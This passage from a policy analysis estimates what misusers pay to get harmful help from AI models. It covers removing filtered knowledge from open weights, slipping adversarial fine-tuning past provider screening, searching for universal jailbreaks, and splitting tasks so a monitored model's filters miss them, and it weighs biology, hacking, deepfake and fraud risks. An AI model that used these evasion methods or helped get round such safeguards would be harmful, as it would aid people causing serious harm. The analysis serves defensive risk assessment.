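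*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) adds the company's scores for two other open models. A table in a Chinese news report, IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, gives more scores and covers two further cybersecurity tests.

| Model | Moonshot's own test | ExploitBench | ExploitGym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | – | – |
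| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% | – | – |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 74.7 | 20.7 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash (open) | 85.7% | – | – |
| GLM-5.3 (open) | 57.1% | 54.4 | 15.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (closed) | – | 91.0 | 34.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra (closed) | – | 100 | 42.4 |

All five scores on Moonshot's own test are multiples of 1/21, so the test probably has only 21 tasks. If so, the released model solved 17 and the unfiltered version 19. A difference of two tasks could easily be chance, especially since each model had three attempts at every task, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), an AI-assisted summary of the company's announcement.

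Even if the difference is real, removing the data left most of the ability in place. K3, the previous model, would have solved seven tasks. The unfiltered version added twelve to that and the released version added ten, so the model gained most of its new skill without the security material. Hacking depends heavily on general programming, which Moonshot wanted to keep. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best for precise facts found in a small proportion of documents, and hacking skill doesn't fit that description.

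The removal also came late in training. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with much more training, so it kept whatever K3 had learned about security in pre-training. The models in *Deep Ignorance* never saw the documents that were filtered out.

TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported that the weights were on Hugging Face on 5 November. The licence allows people to modify and fine-tune the model, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

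Nobody appears to have published a price for restoring the missing skill. As a rough illustration, an attack that used 305 million tokens, as the one in *Deep Ignorance* did, would take 350 to 9,400 GPU-hours on K3.1 Pro. The low figure is based on the 104 billion parameters that the model uses for each token, and the high one on all 2.8 trillion. At the median H100 price, that is $1,400 to $37,000, excluding data and labour. Training on that text might not restore the skill, and rebuilding the reinforcement learning exercises that Moonshot left out could cost considerably more.

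Few misusers would have a reason to pay to restore the knowledge left out of K3.1 Pro, because anyone who wants a better hacking model can download DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, which solved one more task on Moonshot's figures. This is consistent with Moonshot's stated aim of not extending the frontier of hacking ability with open weights. The company never claimed to have made the model harmless. Colville notes in *Closing in on Mythos 5* that K3.1 Pro was still only a few points behind Anthropic's Mythos 5 on one important benchmark.

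Other developers are trying similar reductions. Tencent cut back the hacking functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, according to Ding and Anderson in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*.

### Supplying the missing text in the prompt

Instead of training the model, an attacker can paste a relevant document into the prompt or connect the model to a search tool.

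O'Brien and colleagues tested filtered models on 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers. The models did well when the prompt included the summary that contained the answer. The researchers then added circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a trained model's processing of hazardous text, and the filtered models mostly stopped using the summaries. But no combination of safeguards withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

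The computing for this route costs almost nothing. K3.1 Pro can read about a million tokens at once, and Moonshot charges $2 per million input tokens, so a full prompt costs about $2. The attacker still has to find the right text. O'Brien and colleagues argue that someone who can find it could read it themselves, in which case the model adds little. That argument is good when the answer is a fact in a document, but weaker when the user needs help understanding a difficult paper or applying it to a practical problem. A more capable model would give more of that help.

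Rathi and Radford see some advantage for defenders even here. A model trained without a subject has to reason about it at length, which gives monitoring software more text in which to spot misuse. This helps only while the developer or another host runs the model.

### What filtering costs the model's other users

A developer can make recovery more expensive by filtering more aggressively, but the model then becomes less useful to ordinary users. Rathi and Radford found that heavier filtering made their models generally worse, including outside medicine. Their best classifier disagreed with the reference labels on about 11% of tokens, and adding even a little more error made the filter much less effective. A developer can compensate for a poor classifier by discarding more text and training a larger model, which is expensive.

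Dual-use subjects are the hardest to handle because the same material can help doctors and security teams as well as poisoners and burglars, and a filter can't predict who will use it. Moonshot argues that open models help organisations inspect and secure their own software, and removing security data makes a model less useful for that work. The tests in *Deep Ignorance* detected no general loss of ability, but the strict filter discarded more than 8% of the documents, and O'Brien and colleagues say this could affect the model in ways that standard tests miss.

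Filtering can also affect how well a model learns to refuse. Rathi and Radford trained their filtered models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with placeholders refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model and answered ordinary questions normally. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

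For closed models, Rathi and Radford suggest offering the filtered version to the public and a complete version to trusted users. The developer could make the complete version by training the filtered model further on the missing material, which would be much cheaper for a company that already has the data and computing power than for an outsider. An open-weight developer can't separate its users this way, because anyone can download whatever it publishes. If it publishes both versions, nobody needs to pay to restore the missing knowledge.

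## What the attacker's other routes cost

Altering an open-weight model is only one way for an attacker to get help with a harmful task. They will pay to remove a safeguard only if that costs less than the next best way of getting the same help. The cost of the alternatives therefore limits how much protection a safeguard can give, however hard it is to remove.

Suppose a developer makes refusals so durable that removing them costs $50,000 instead of $10. If a misuser can get equally good help elsewhere for $300, they will spend $300, and the stronger safeguard has added only $290 to their costs:

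**added cost = the lower of (new removal cost, cheapest alternative) − old removal cost**

The price of each route should include the risk of getting caught. If a $300 route has a 5% chance of detection, and the attacker would pay $20,000 to avoid detection, the route's full cost is $1,300 ($300 plus 5% of $20,000). A route is an alternative only if it leads to a model good enough for the task.

The cap matters for tamper-resistant safeguards and data filtering, where developers may accept a less capable model to make removal expensive. It hardly matters for ordinary refusals, because removing them from a small open-weight model is usually the cheapest route.

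### Models released with little safety training

Some models already refuse very little, so a misuser needs only hardware and the time to choose a model. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) found that web searches and open-weight models without safety training were enough to solve most of the tasks researchers use to test for misuse.

They then wrote harder questions and found that strong models would answer those too. DeepSeek V3, Qwen3 and GPT-4.1 agreed on the answers to 4,042 of 4,800 harmful questions, mostly about biology and hacking. The first two are open-weight models. Claude Sonnet models refused about 30% of those 4,042 questions.

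Some closed models were nearly as willing to answer. On the 50 hardest biology questions, OpenAI's o3-mini gave the right answer 78% of the time when asked directly, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 65%. A company can withdraw a closed model, but nobody can recall the published weights of DeepSeek V3 or Qwen3. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for o3-mini.

A small model that doesn't refuse costs almost nothing to use, and an attacker who starts from a base model can train it to follow instructions for $50 to a few thousand dollars. Paying to remove safeguards makes sense when the task needs a strong model and every strong open-weight model refuses, because this route then fails.

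### Altering a closed model through its provider

In 2023, researchers used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to undo GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals with ten examples. Stanford HAI later suggested that closed models might be easier to defend if companies inspected their customers' data, and companies have since started doing this.

Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes two automatic checks. The first screens the customer's examples for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm before training starts. The second holds simulated conversations with the trained model and blocks it if it gives too many harmful answers. Microsoft doesn't charge for a job that fails either check, so an attacker loses only time on a failed attempt, though it may leave a record on their account. According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, the company tests each trained model in 13 categories,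 including advice on illicit acts, and blocks any model that fails too often in any of them.

Customers complain that the screening is too strict. In *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user reports that the company refused a file that its public screening tool had mostly passed. People in another thread, *Fine-tuning blocked*, report similar refusals of files they describe as clean. Nobody has checked these claims, but false alarms like these would be a drawback of strict screening.

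Screening can still miss an attack if no single example looks harmful. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) used eight published attacks of this kind to alter OpenAI models through the company's own service. Basic screening of the data caught none of the attacks. They also built an AI agent that could read the training data and question the model before and after training. It flagged 56.2% of the malicious jobs and wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless ones.

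The 1% false-alarm rate is uncertain because it comes from a single false alarm in 100 audits of just five harmless models. When the threshold allowed no false alarms, the same agent caught only 6.2% of the malicious jobs, although a version with fewer tools caught 45.3%.

Even a reliable 1% false-alarm rate would be hard to manage. If one job in 1,000 were malicious, the agent would catch about 56 of the 100 malicious jobs in every 100,000 and wrongly flag about 1,000 jobs from ordinary customers. A misuser would get past it 44% of the time and would need about 2.3 attempts on average, if the company let them keep trying. Closing the account after the first alarm would raise the misuser's cost much more.

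Adding more checks helps but doesn't stop every attack. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes an attack on GPT-4 that got past four layers of defence, and predicts that providers will get faster at detecting it.

OpenAI is also closing its fine-tuning service. Organisations that had never fine-tuned a model have been unable to start since 7 May 2026, and those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days have been unable to train new ones since 2 July. No customer will be able to train a new model after 6 January 2027. Microsoft will let current customers go on training gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini, according to davevoutila (2026), *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, a post on a Microsoft blog.

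The models available this way are also old. OpenAI's guide to supervised fine-tuning lists only the GPT-4.1 family, from April 2025. By July 2026, leading open-weight models were only months behind closed ones at hacking, so they are probably better at it than GPT-4.1. Few attackers now have a reason to take this route.

### Jailbreaking a closed model

An attacker who jailbreaks a closed model may have to pay to find a new jailbreak each time the company fixes the last one. *AI Security Leaderboard*, by Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates the price of finding one.

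They counted only "universal" jailbreaks, which get harmful answers to at least 75% of the test requests in one field. The five fields were chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats, with 72 requests each. They tested 1,000 random combinations of 67 known techniques, and another 500 that an experienced tester had put together. Their dollar measure applies to the random search and is roughly:

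**search cost = price per attempt × candidates tried × attempts per candidate**

Each attempt costs what the company charges for the text sent and received. The number of candidates an attacker tries depends on how rare the working ones are and how much they differ from each other. Ten versions of one trick are harder to find by chance than ten separate tricks, so the attacker has to try more candidates.

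The number of attempts per candidate depends on whether the attacker screens candidates before testing them fully. The measure assumes an attacker who tries each candidate on eight requests and drops it if it works on fewer than half. Candidates that survive get a full test of 103 attempts, and the search stops at the first one that passes. If one candidate in 20 survives the screening, this attacker averages about 13 attempts per candidate, compared with 103 for an attacker who skips it.

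| Model | Thrifty attacker, all fields except biology | Attacker who skips the check, all fields except biology | Biology, either attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 to $206 | $719 to $954 | Over $14,200 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 to $581 | $1,900 to $6,200 | Over $14,200 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |

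If the attacker doesn't mind which field the jailbreak works in, the price falls to $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

"Over $14,200" means the search found no universal jailbreak. Timm and colleagues are 95% confident that an attacker using their method would have to spend at least that much to find one, if one exists. They give the same figure for every model on which the search failed, even though their formula uses each model's own price, so the figure can't show which of the two strongest models is harder to jailbreak.

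The dollar figures cover only the fees for using the model. Timm and colleagues say their estimate assumes an attacker who already has the tools, so it is better for comparing models than as an absolute price. Skill also makes a big difference. Against Grok 4.5, 6% of the random candidates were universal, compared with 77% of those the experienced tester put together. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 2% and 46%. An expert would therefore need far fewer tries, while a beginner without the tools would have to spend much more time.

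The estimates could be too high or too low for other reasons. The automated judge missed about 24% of the answers that people had marked as successful jailbreaks, which makes jailbreaks look rarer and more expensive than they are. The researchers left out more expensive methods that adapt to the model's replies and can work better against strong defences. But they also didn't check whether the answers were accurate, so some of the jailbreaks may be less useful to a misuser than they seem.

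Jailbreaks also stop working. The experienced tester found ten universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 but none for its successor, Grok 4.5, though the newer model did no better in most other fields. FAR.AI shared its results with the companies before publishing them, so the July prices may already be out of date.

Timm and colleagues point out that a misuser blocked by one model could "shop around" for another. Anyone satisfied with Grok 4.5 faces a price of $58, however much Anthropic and OpenAI spend on defence. The strong safeguards on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol therefore mainly prevent misuse of capabilities that the other models lack.

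### Splitting a task between two models

An attacker can also ask a strong closed model for harmless-looking parts of a harmful task, then have a weak model without refusals put the answers together. Brown and colleagues call this covert misuse. They compare it with the Las Vegas attack of January 2025, in which a man blew up a vehicle outside a hotel after asking ChatGPT separate questions that looked innocent on their own, though there is no sign that he used a second model.

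They measure how much the strong model adds:

**misuse uplift = share of harmful tasks completed with the strong model's help − share the weak model completes alone**

They tested this on the 50 biology questions, with a 7-billion-parameter model as the weak one. The table shows the share of questions an attacker got right by asking directly, by using the best of four jailbreak methods, and by splitting the task.

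| Strong model | Asking directly | Best jailbreak | Splitting the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 67.3% | 65.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |

Splitting questions into harmless-looking parts helped most with GPT-5, which refused nearly every full question but answered 48% of the parts. The weak model alone did little better than guessing. If guessing scores 25%, as on the test these questions came from, the uplift with GPT-5 was about 26 points.

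That baseline is low partly because the researchers kept only questions that two weak models usually got wrong. They also required DeepSeek V3, Qwen3 and GPT-4.1 to agree on each question, and treated the shared answer as correct. An attacker who could run DeepSeek V3 or Qwen3 would therefore score close to 100% on this test without splitting anything. The experiment shows how much a closed model helps someone limited to a small one, but not that splitting beats using a strong open-weight model.

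The computing is cheap. Brown and colleagues allowed 12 calls to the strong model per question. At 1,000 tokens per answer and $15 per million tokens, the price several hosts charge for Kimi K3, that would cost about 18 cents a question. Altering the weak model, if necessary, costs under a dollar. Labour is probably the main expense, because a real task is longer than a multiple-choice question and someone has to judge whether the assembled answer is right.

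Split tasks are also harder to spot than jailbreaks. Brown and colleagues measured how often a filter rated a harmful request as more suspicious than a harmless one. Guessing would give 50%. A standard filter scored 71% for jailbreaks and 60% for split tasks. Training it on examples of each raised the scores to 89% and 76%.

A larger model reached 86% when it reviewed each user's most suspicious requests together, up from 71% when it judged requests without that history. This method depends on the company linking all of a person's requests, and it still produced many false alarms when harmful requests were a small part of someone's use.

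### How the routes compare

For someone deciding whether to strengthen the safeguards on a new open-weight model, the attacker's most important alternative is usually another open-weight model. If an equally capable one is already available in altered form, the cap on what a safeguard can add to the attacker's costs is close to zero, as with Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4.1-Flash in hacking. A stronger safeguard is worth most on a model that is clearly ahead of other open models in a field where the closed alternatives are expensive.

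Biology may be such a field, since in its tests FAR.AI couldn't jailbreak any of the four closed models there for less than $14,200. The data needed to restore filtered biology knowledge might cost tens of thousands of dollars, so the cap wouldn't necessarily cancel the benefit of filtering.

The table ranks the routes from 1 (most attractive to a misuser) to 5 (least attractive). The ranks are rough judgements, and the order could differ for a particular task.

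| Route | Money | Skill | Chance of detection | Strength of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model with little safety training | 1: almost nothing for a small model | 1: installing a program | 1 (tied): runs in private | 4 (tied): often small or old |
| Removing refusals from an open-weight model | 2: nothing for a shared copy, up to about $6,000 for the first removal from the largest | 2: running a tool, or downloading a copy | 1 (tied): runs in private | 2: up to the best open-weight model |
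| Splitting a task | 3: cents per question, plus labour | 3: judging the assembled answer | 3: low per request, higher if the company reviews the whole account | 3: part of a strong closed model's ability |
| Fine-tuning service | 4: under $245 in 2023 | 5: getting past several checks | 5: the company inspects the data and the model | 4 (tied): older closed models |
| Jailbreaking a closed model | 5: $58 to over $14,200, plus tools | 4: experience, or good tools | 4: the company sees every request | 1: up to the best closed model, if a jailbreak exists |

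## Removal cost beside the other obstacles to serious misuse

How much the cost of removing a safeguard matters depends on the other obstacles to the misuse. All the routes compared so far end with a model that gives useful answers. At that point, someone who wants to release a pathogen or break into a company still has most of the work to do, while someone who wants a fake sexual image of a colleague has almost finished.

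### Finding the binding obstacle

The binding obstacle is the stage that does most to limit a project's chance of success. If a project fails whenever any one of its stages fails, its chance of success is:

**chance of success = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ**

Here p₁ is the chance of passing the first stage, p₂ is the chance of passing the second for someone who has passed the first, and so on up to the last stage, k. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) applies this formula to biological attacks. The formula is exact because each chance is for someone who has passed every earlier stage.

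The table shows an invented project with four stages and a 0.3% chance of success.

| Stage | Chance of passing | Chance for the whole project if this stage became certain |
|---|---|---|
| Getting useful instructions | 80% | 0.375% |
| Getting materials | 30% | 1% |
| Doing the practical work | 5% | 6% |
| Carrying out the plan without being stopped | 25% | 1.2% |

The project's chance of success rises in proportion to the chance of passing each stage. People already pass the instructions stage 80% of the time, so perfect instructions would make this project only 1.25 times as likely to succeed. Practical work is the main obstacle, since guaranteeing success at that stage would make the project 20 times as likely to succeed.

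The cost of removing a safeguard adds to a project's other costs, so raising it matters less when the project is already expensive. Raising it from $10 to $1,000 adds about 1% to the total for a project that needs $100,000 of other things. If the other things cost $5, the same increase multiplies the total by 67.

The formula needs some care because many stages have more than one route through them, and improving a poor route adds little when a good one exists. Suppose a hacker can get into a network with stolen passwords 40% of the time and through a software flaw 5% of the time. If the two are independent, doubling the second figure to 10% raises the overall chance of getting in from 43% to 46%.

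A stage can also go badly without failing outright. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) notes that some early steps of an attack, such as gathering information about the target, arguably cannot fail, but that doing them poorly lowers the chance of success in later steps. Similarly, a weak altered model might get someone past the instructions stage, but with poor instructions that make success in the laboratory less likely.

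A small chance of success is also less reassuring when many people try. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* estimates risk as:

**expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success**

If each attempt has a 0.3% chance of success, ten attempts a year would produce one success every 33 years on average, and a thousand attempts would produce three a year. Cheap removal of safeguards could raise both the number of attempts and the chance that each one works.

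### Biology: what novices managed in a laboratory

In published threat models for biological weapons, the main barrier is informational at some stages and physical at others. So far, AI has helped much more with the informational stages.

The best evidence on the physical side comes from a randomised trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. They gave 77 of them access to the internet and to the leading models of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the other 76 access to the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants tried to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a virus that does not cause disease. The researchers gave them no instructions for these three core tasks, which together stand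 in for the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence.

The models ran without the filters that normally screen for dangerous requests, so the trial comes close to measuring what a novice would have gained in mid-2025 if removing the safeguards had cost nothing.

Any gain from the models was too small for the trial to detect. Four of the 77 participants with models completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). This surprised most experts. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 forecasters, including biosecurity experts, virologists and people with strong forecasting records, to predict the results before they came out.

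| | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Median forecast | 27% | 12% |
| What the researchers assumed when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The virologists, who knew most about the work, were the furthest out. Their median forecasts were 40% with models and 30% without.

So few people finished that the main comparison gives little information about the size of the effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at these completion rates, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They therefore pooled the data from all the tasks after the fact and estimated that a model makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The effect could be anything from a modest hindrance to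 a large help, but a model probably doesn't make success more than 2.6 times as likely.

The pooled estimate for the three core tasks together was a gain of only 1.32 times, whereas gains of 1.4 times at each of three successive stages would multiply to about 2.7 times.

Models did help people get started. The group with models was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, and it successfully grew cells about six days sooner. It did worse where a task depended on exact details. Models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong supplies, errors that a novice can't easily spot. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model, perhaps because much of the work is easier to copy from a video than from written instructions.

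A small earlier study points the same way. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), Los Alamos National Laboratory employees who had never done this kind of work tried a simpler task with help from AI. The paper's main argument is that real uplift means making an untrained person skilled enough to do the work competently, which is a higher bar than giving them the right facts.

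A real project would also be harder than the trial. The researchers supplied the laboratory, equipment and materials, simplified some tasks, and did not ask anyone to combine the steps into one process. The 5% is the chance of passing one stage under good conditions. It would have to be multiplied by the chances of passing the other stages to estimate the chance of completing them all.

### Biology: work done on a computer

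The results are very different for work done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult questions and computing problems related to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with access to models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts who had no AI help on three of the four tests where a comparison was possible.

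The study was small and some of its questions had appeared online with answers, but its result has a wide margin, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting all the help the models could give.

Of the participants asked, 89.6% reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information from models with their usual safeguards. If most novices can already get through a stage, removing the safeguards can improve their chances only a little. This fits the first row of the invented table best.

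AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with software tools, can do some of this work without a person. *ABC-Bench* (2026) found that leading agents match or exceed human experts on a set of tasks that combine biology with programming. The scores exclude cases where a model refused, so they measure what an agent can do when it doesn't refuse. In one test, an agent wrote instructions for a laboratory robot, which successfully assembled DNA.

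*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review published in September 2026, compares the laboratory trial with the study by Zhang and colleagues and concludes that models may help substantially more with digital analysis than with physical work. On current evidence, the main obstacles for a novice appear to be hands-on skill, materials and equipment, and removing refusals is a very small part of the total cost.

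### Why the laboratory result may not last

That conclusion depends on who the misuser is and which model they have. The trial used models from mid-2025, and GPT-5 became available only partway through. No comparable trial appears to have tested 2026 models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, because newer models make fewer mistakes with sequences and protocols and people are getting better at using them. Each participant had only four hours of training in using a model, and 40% of the group with models never uploaded a picture to ask what had gone wrong.

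One of the people who ran the trial makes a related point in a post for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. A trial measures the model's ability combined with the participants' skill in using it. Other people may take months to build tools that make a model more useful, so the trial could understate how much the same models would help a misuser a year later. The post also says the result lowered the estimate of current risk, which seems right.

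Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters to predict the results of repeating the trial. After learning the 2025 result, the forecasters expected 7% of novices with models to complete the core tasks in 2026 and 11% in 2030. Their forecasts for the first trial were poor, though they erred by expecting too much from the models.

They also estimated the chance that people would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. The median was 0.3%, and it fell to 0.2% after they saw the trial's results. If a future trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with models and only 5% without, they would put the chance at 0.7%. A fivefold improvement in laboratory success would roughly double their initial estimate. That makes sense if laboratory skill is only one obstacle among several, or if they think most of the risk comes from accidents and people who already have training.

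Trained people may be the more important group. In *Who Should We Fear More*, Sandberg and Nelson (2020) model an attack as a series of steps that an actor must all complete, with many weak actors and a few powerful ones. The most likely culprit in their model is a powerful actor, even though weak actors are far more numerous. As the number of steps falls, however, weaker actors quickly become the more likely culprits.

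This suggests that the cost of removing safeguards makes little difference to the most and least capable actors. A government laboratory can afford any of the sums given in earlier sections, and a complete novice fails at the lab work whether or not the model refuses. The cost matters most for somebody in between, such as a graduate student with some practical skill and a gap in their knowledge that a willing model could fill. The novice trial did not test people like this. According to the METR post, trials with teams of experts will be much harder to design, and researchers should start trying out ways to run them.

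### Hacking: how far open models trail

Hacking happens entirely on computers, so a model can attempt every stage itself. Someone misusing an altered open-weight model is limited mainly by how capable the model is.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute estimated from two kinds of test that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones. On 70 short tasks, the open model GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as the best closed models from February. On longer simulated attacks, it got about as far as a closed model from November 2025. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The Institute cautions that the comparison doesn't show whether open models will repeat the large jump that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

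The first test of Kimi K3 suggested that they had not done so by July. The Institute evaluated K3 jointly with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), shortly before Moonshot AI published the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. A model has to turn each flaw into a working attack, known as an exploit, and earns partial credit for partial progress. The exact scores in the table come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

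| | Leading US models | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 76.2% | 32.2% | 24.4% |
| Exploits that gave full control, out of 41 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Average step reached in a 32-step simulated attack | 28.5 | 17 | 11 |

The testers switched off the outer safeguards of the US models, so the comparison measures only ability. They did not need to do this for K3, because its safeguards did not stop it from trying to write exploits or attack the simulated network. Removing those safeguards would therefore not have helped a misuser on these tasks.

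The simulated attack runs through a company network of about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven. The network had no defenders, and nothing happened when a model did something that would normally set off an alarm. The institutes conclude that K3 can attack small, poorly defended systems by itself once somebody has given it a way in.

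The Decoder suggests that K3's weakness may come from its training data. The US government's science adviser has accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of one of Anthropic's models. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so those outputs would contain little about hacking. If the accusation is true, the safeguards on a closed model may have limited what an open one learned. The evidence is circumstantial, though, and K3 may just have had less training in hacking.

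K3's results no longer reflect the current gap. In the autumn, Moonshot reported an ExploitBench score of 74.7 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, close to the average of the leading US models in July. Different testers produced the figures, so they may not be exactly comparable, and the newest closed models had moved further ahead by then. Open models are reaching the level closed models had a few months earlier, as the Institute's estimate would predict.

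### What running an agent costs

Running an attack with a model that can finish it now costs less than hiring a person. The UK AI Security Institute gives prices for one run of the simulated attack, with a limit of 100 million tokens, and for short tasks that both models in a pair always solved.

| Model | One simulated attack | One short task |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 (closed) | About $85 | $15.17 |
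| GLM-5.2 (open) | About $46 | $6.12 |
| Opus 4.5 (closed) | About $85 | $12.50 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (open) | $1.19 | $0.28 |

The short-task figures are comparable only within each pair, because the two pairs solved different tasks. These figures all use the developers' advertised prices, and another host may charge more or less.

The cost of a run understates the cost of a successful attack because many runs fail. A $1.19 run of DeepSeek V4-Pro completed fewer steps than a closed model from seven months earlier, and GLM-5.2 stalled around step 11 on average. K3 finished once in ten tries. Its list price is three-fifths of Opus 4.6's, so a run would cost about $51 if the two models' discounts for previously read text are similar. At one success in ten, a completed attack would cost about $510. With so few tries, the true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%, which puts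 the cost between roughly $115 and $20,000.

*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) uses a rate of $100 to $250 an hour for security specialists, so twenty hours of an expert's time would cost $2,000 to $5,000. K3 is therefore probably cheaper than a hired expert against a network with no defences, but the estimate is too rough to be sure.

Real targets are harder, and finding new flaws in them takes many attempts. Pesoli and colleagues work through Anthropic's published figures for Mythos Preview. One run that found a serious flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed. The campaign took about 1,000 runs, cost under $20,000 and produced "several dozen" findings. If that means 24 to 48, the average cost per finding was at most about $420 to $830.

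Somebody then has to check the findings. When Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 reports of suspected flaws in the Firefox browser, 22 turned out to be genuine vulnerabilities. Pesoli and colleagues estimate that checking 112 reports would take $5,600 to $56,000 of expert time. Their paper is about defenders, but an attacker also has to sort good findings from bad ones.

A real flaw may still be useless for an attack. In another of Anthropic's experiments, several hundred attempts costing about $4,000 produced two crude browser exploits, which worked only because the testers had turned off some of the browser's protections. Reliable exploits that work quietly against a fully protected device are so scarce that in 2024 one broker was offering $5 million to $7 million for those that break into iPhones. Even the earlier estimate of $6,000 to alter K3 is about a tenth of one percent of that price.

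Most attackers don't need such exploits. Pesoli and colleagues cite Verizon's 2025 survey of data breaches, in which attackers got in through software flaws in 20% of cases, with stolen credentials in 22% and by phishing (tricking people with fake messages) in 16%. They argue that attackers choose the cheapest reliable path, so cheaper discovery of flaws does not translate directly into more break-ins. On this view, a hacker's main obstacle is more often the model's limited ability, the effort of checking its work, or the need to avoid detection, and rarely the model's refusals.

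### Abusive images, harassment and fraud

Making a sexual image of a real person without consent takes very few steps. The perpetrator needs some pictures of the victim, a generator that will process them, and a computer. The computing costs about 20 cents by the earlier estimate. The process requires no materials and little skill, and the first usable image is already harmful.

Nearly every other stage in the formula has a chance of success close to 1, so the safeguard is the main obstacle, or would be if it held. The same is true of using a chatbot to write abuse aimed at one person, since sending a message takes little effort.

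Having to spend a little money or effort could therefore deter people from making deepfakes, though it would never deter misuse in biology. The uploaders that Hawkins and colleagues studied earned almost nothing from their deepfake variants, and many of them would probably not have paid $50 or spent a weekend on one. But this deterrent works only if each user has to alter a model themselves, and once someone shares an altered general-purpose generator, nobody else has to. The rules of sharing sites and the criminal law therefore matter more for this kind of misuse than stronger safeguards in the weights.

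Each AI-made abuse image harms far fewer people than an epidemic would, but the number of attempts is enormous and most succeed. The Internet Watch Foundation's counts don't show how many of these images came from altered models, so the argument that removal cost matters here is based on the small number of stages, not on a measured effect.

Fraud lies between images and hacking. A fraudster has to find people to contact, persuade them, collect the money and avoid getting caught, and a model helps mainly with the persuading. Refusals are also a weak barrier, because a fake bank message looks much like a real one, and a fraudster can often ask an ordinary chatbot for it without saying what it is for. Using an altered model removes the risk that a company will notice and close the account, which matters more to someone sending thousands of messages.

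Removal costs very little per message at that scale. Writing 100,000 messages of 200 tokens each takes 20 million tokens, which would cost $300 at K3's usual price of $15 per million and much less with a small model. A $10 removal adds a hundredth of a cent per message. For most fraudsters, the main obstacle is probably collecting the money without getting caught, and a language model helps little with that.

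### Whether removal is too cheap to matter

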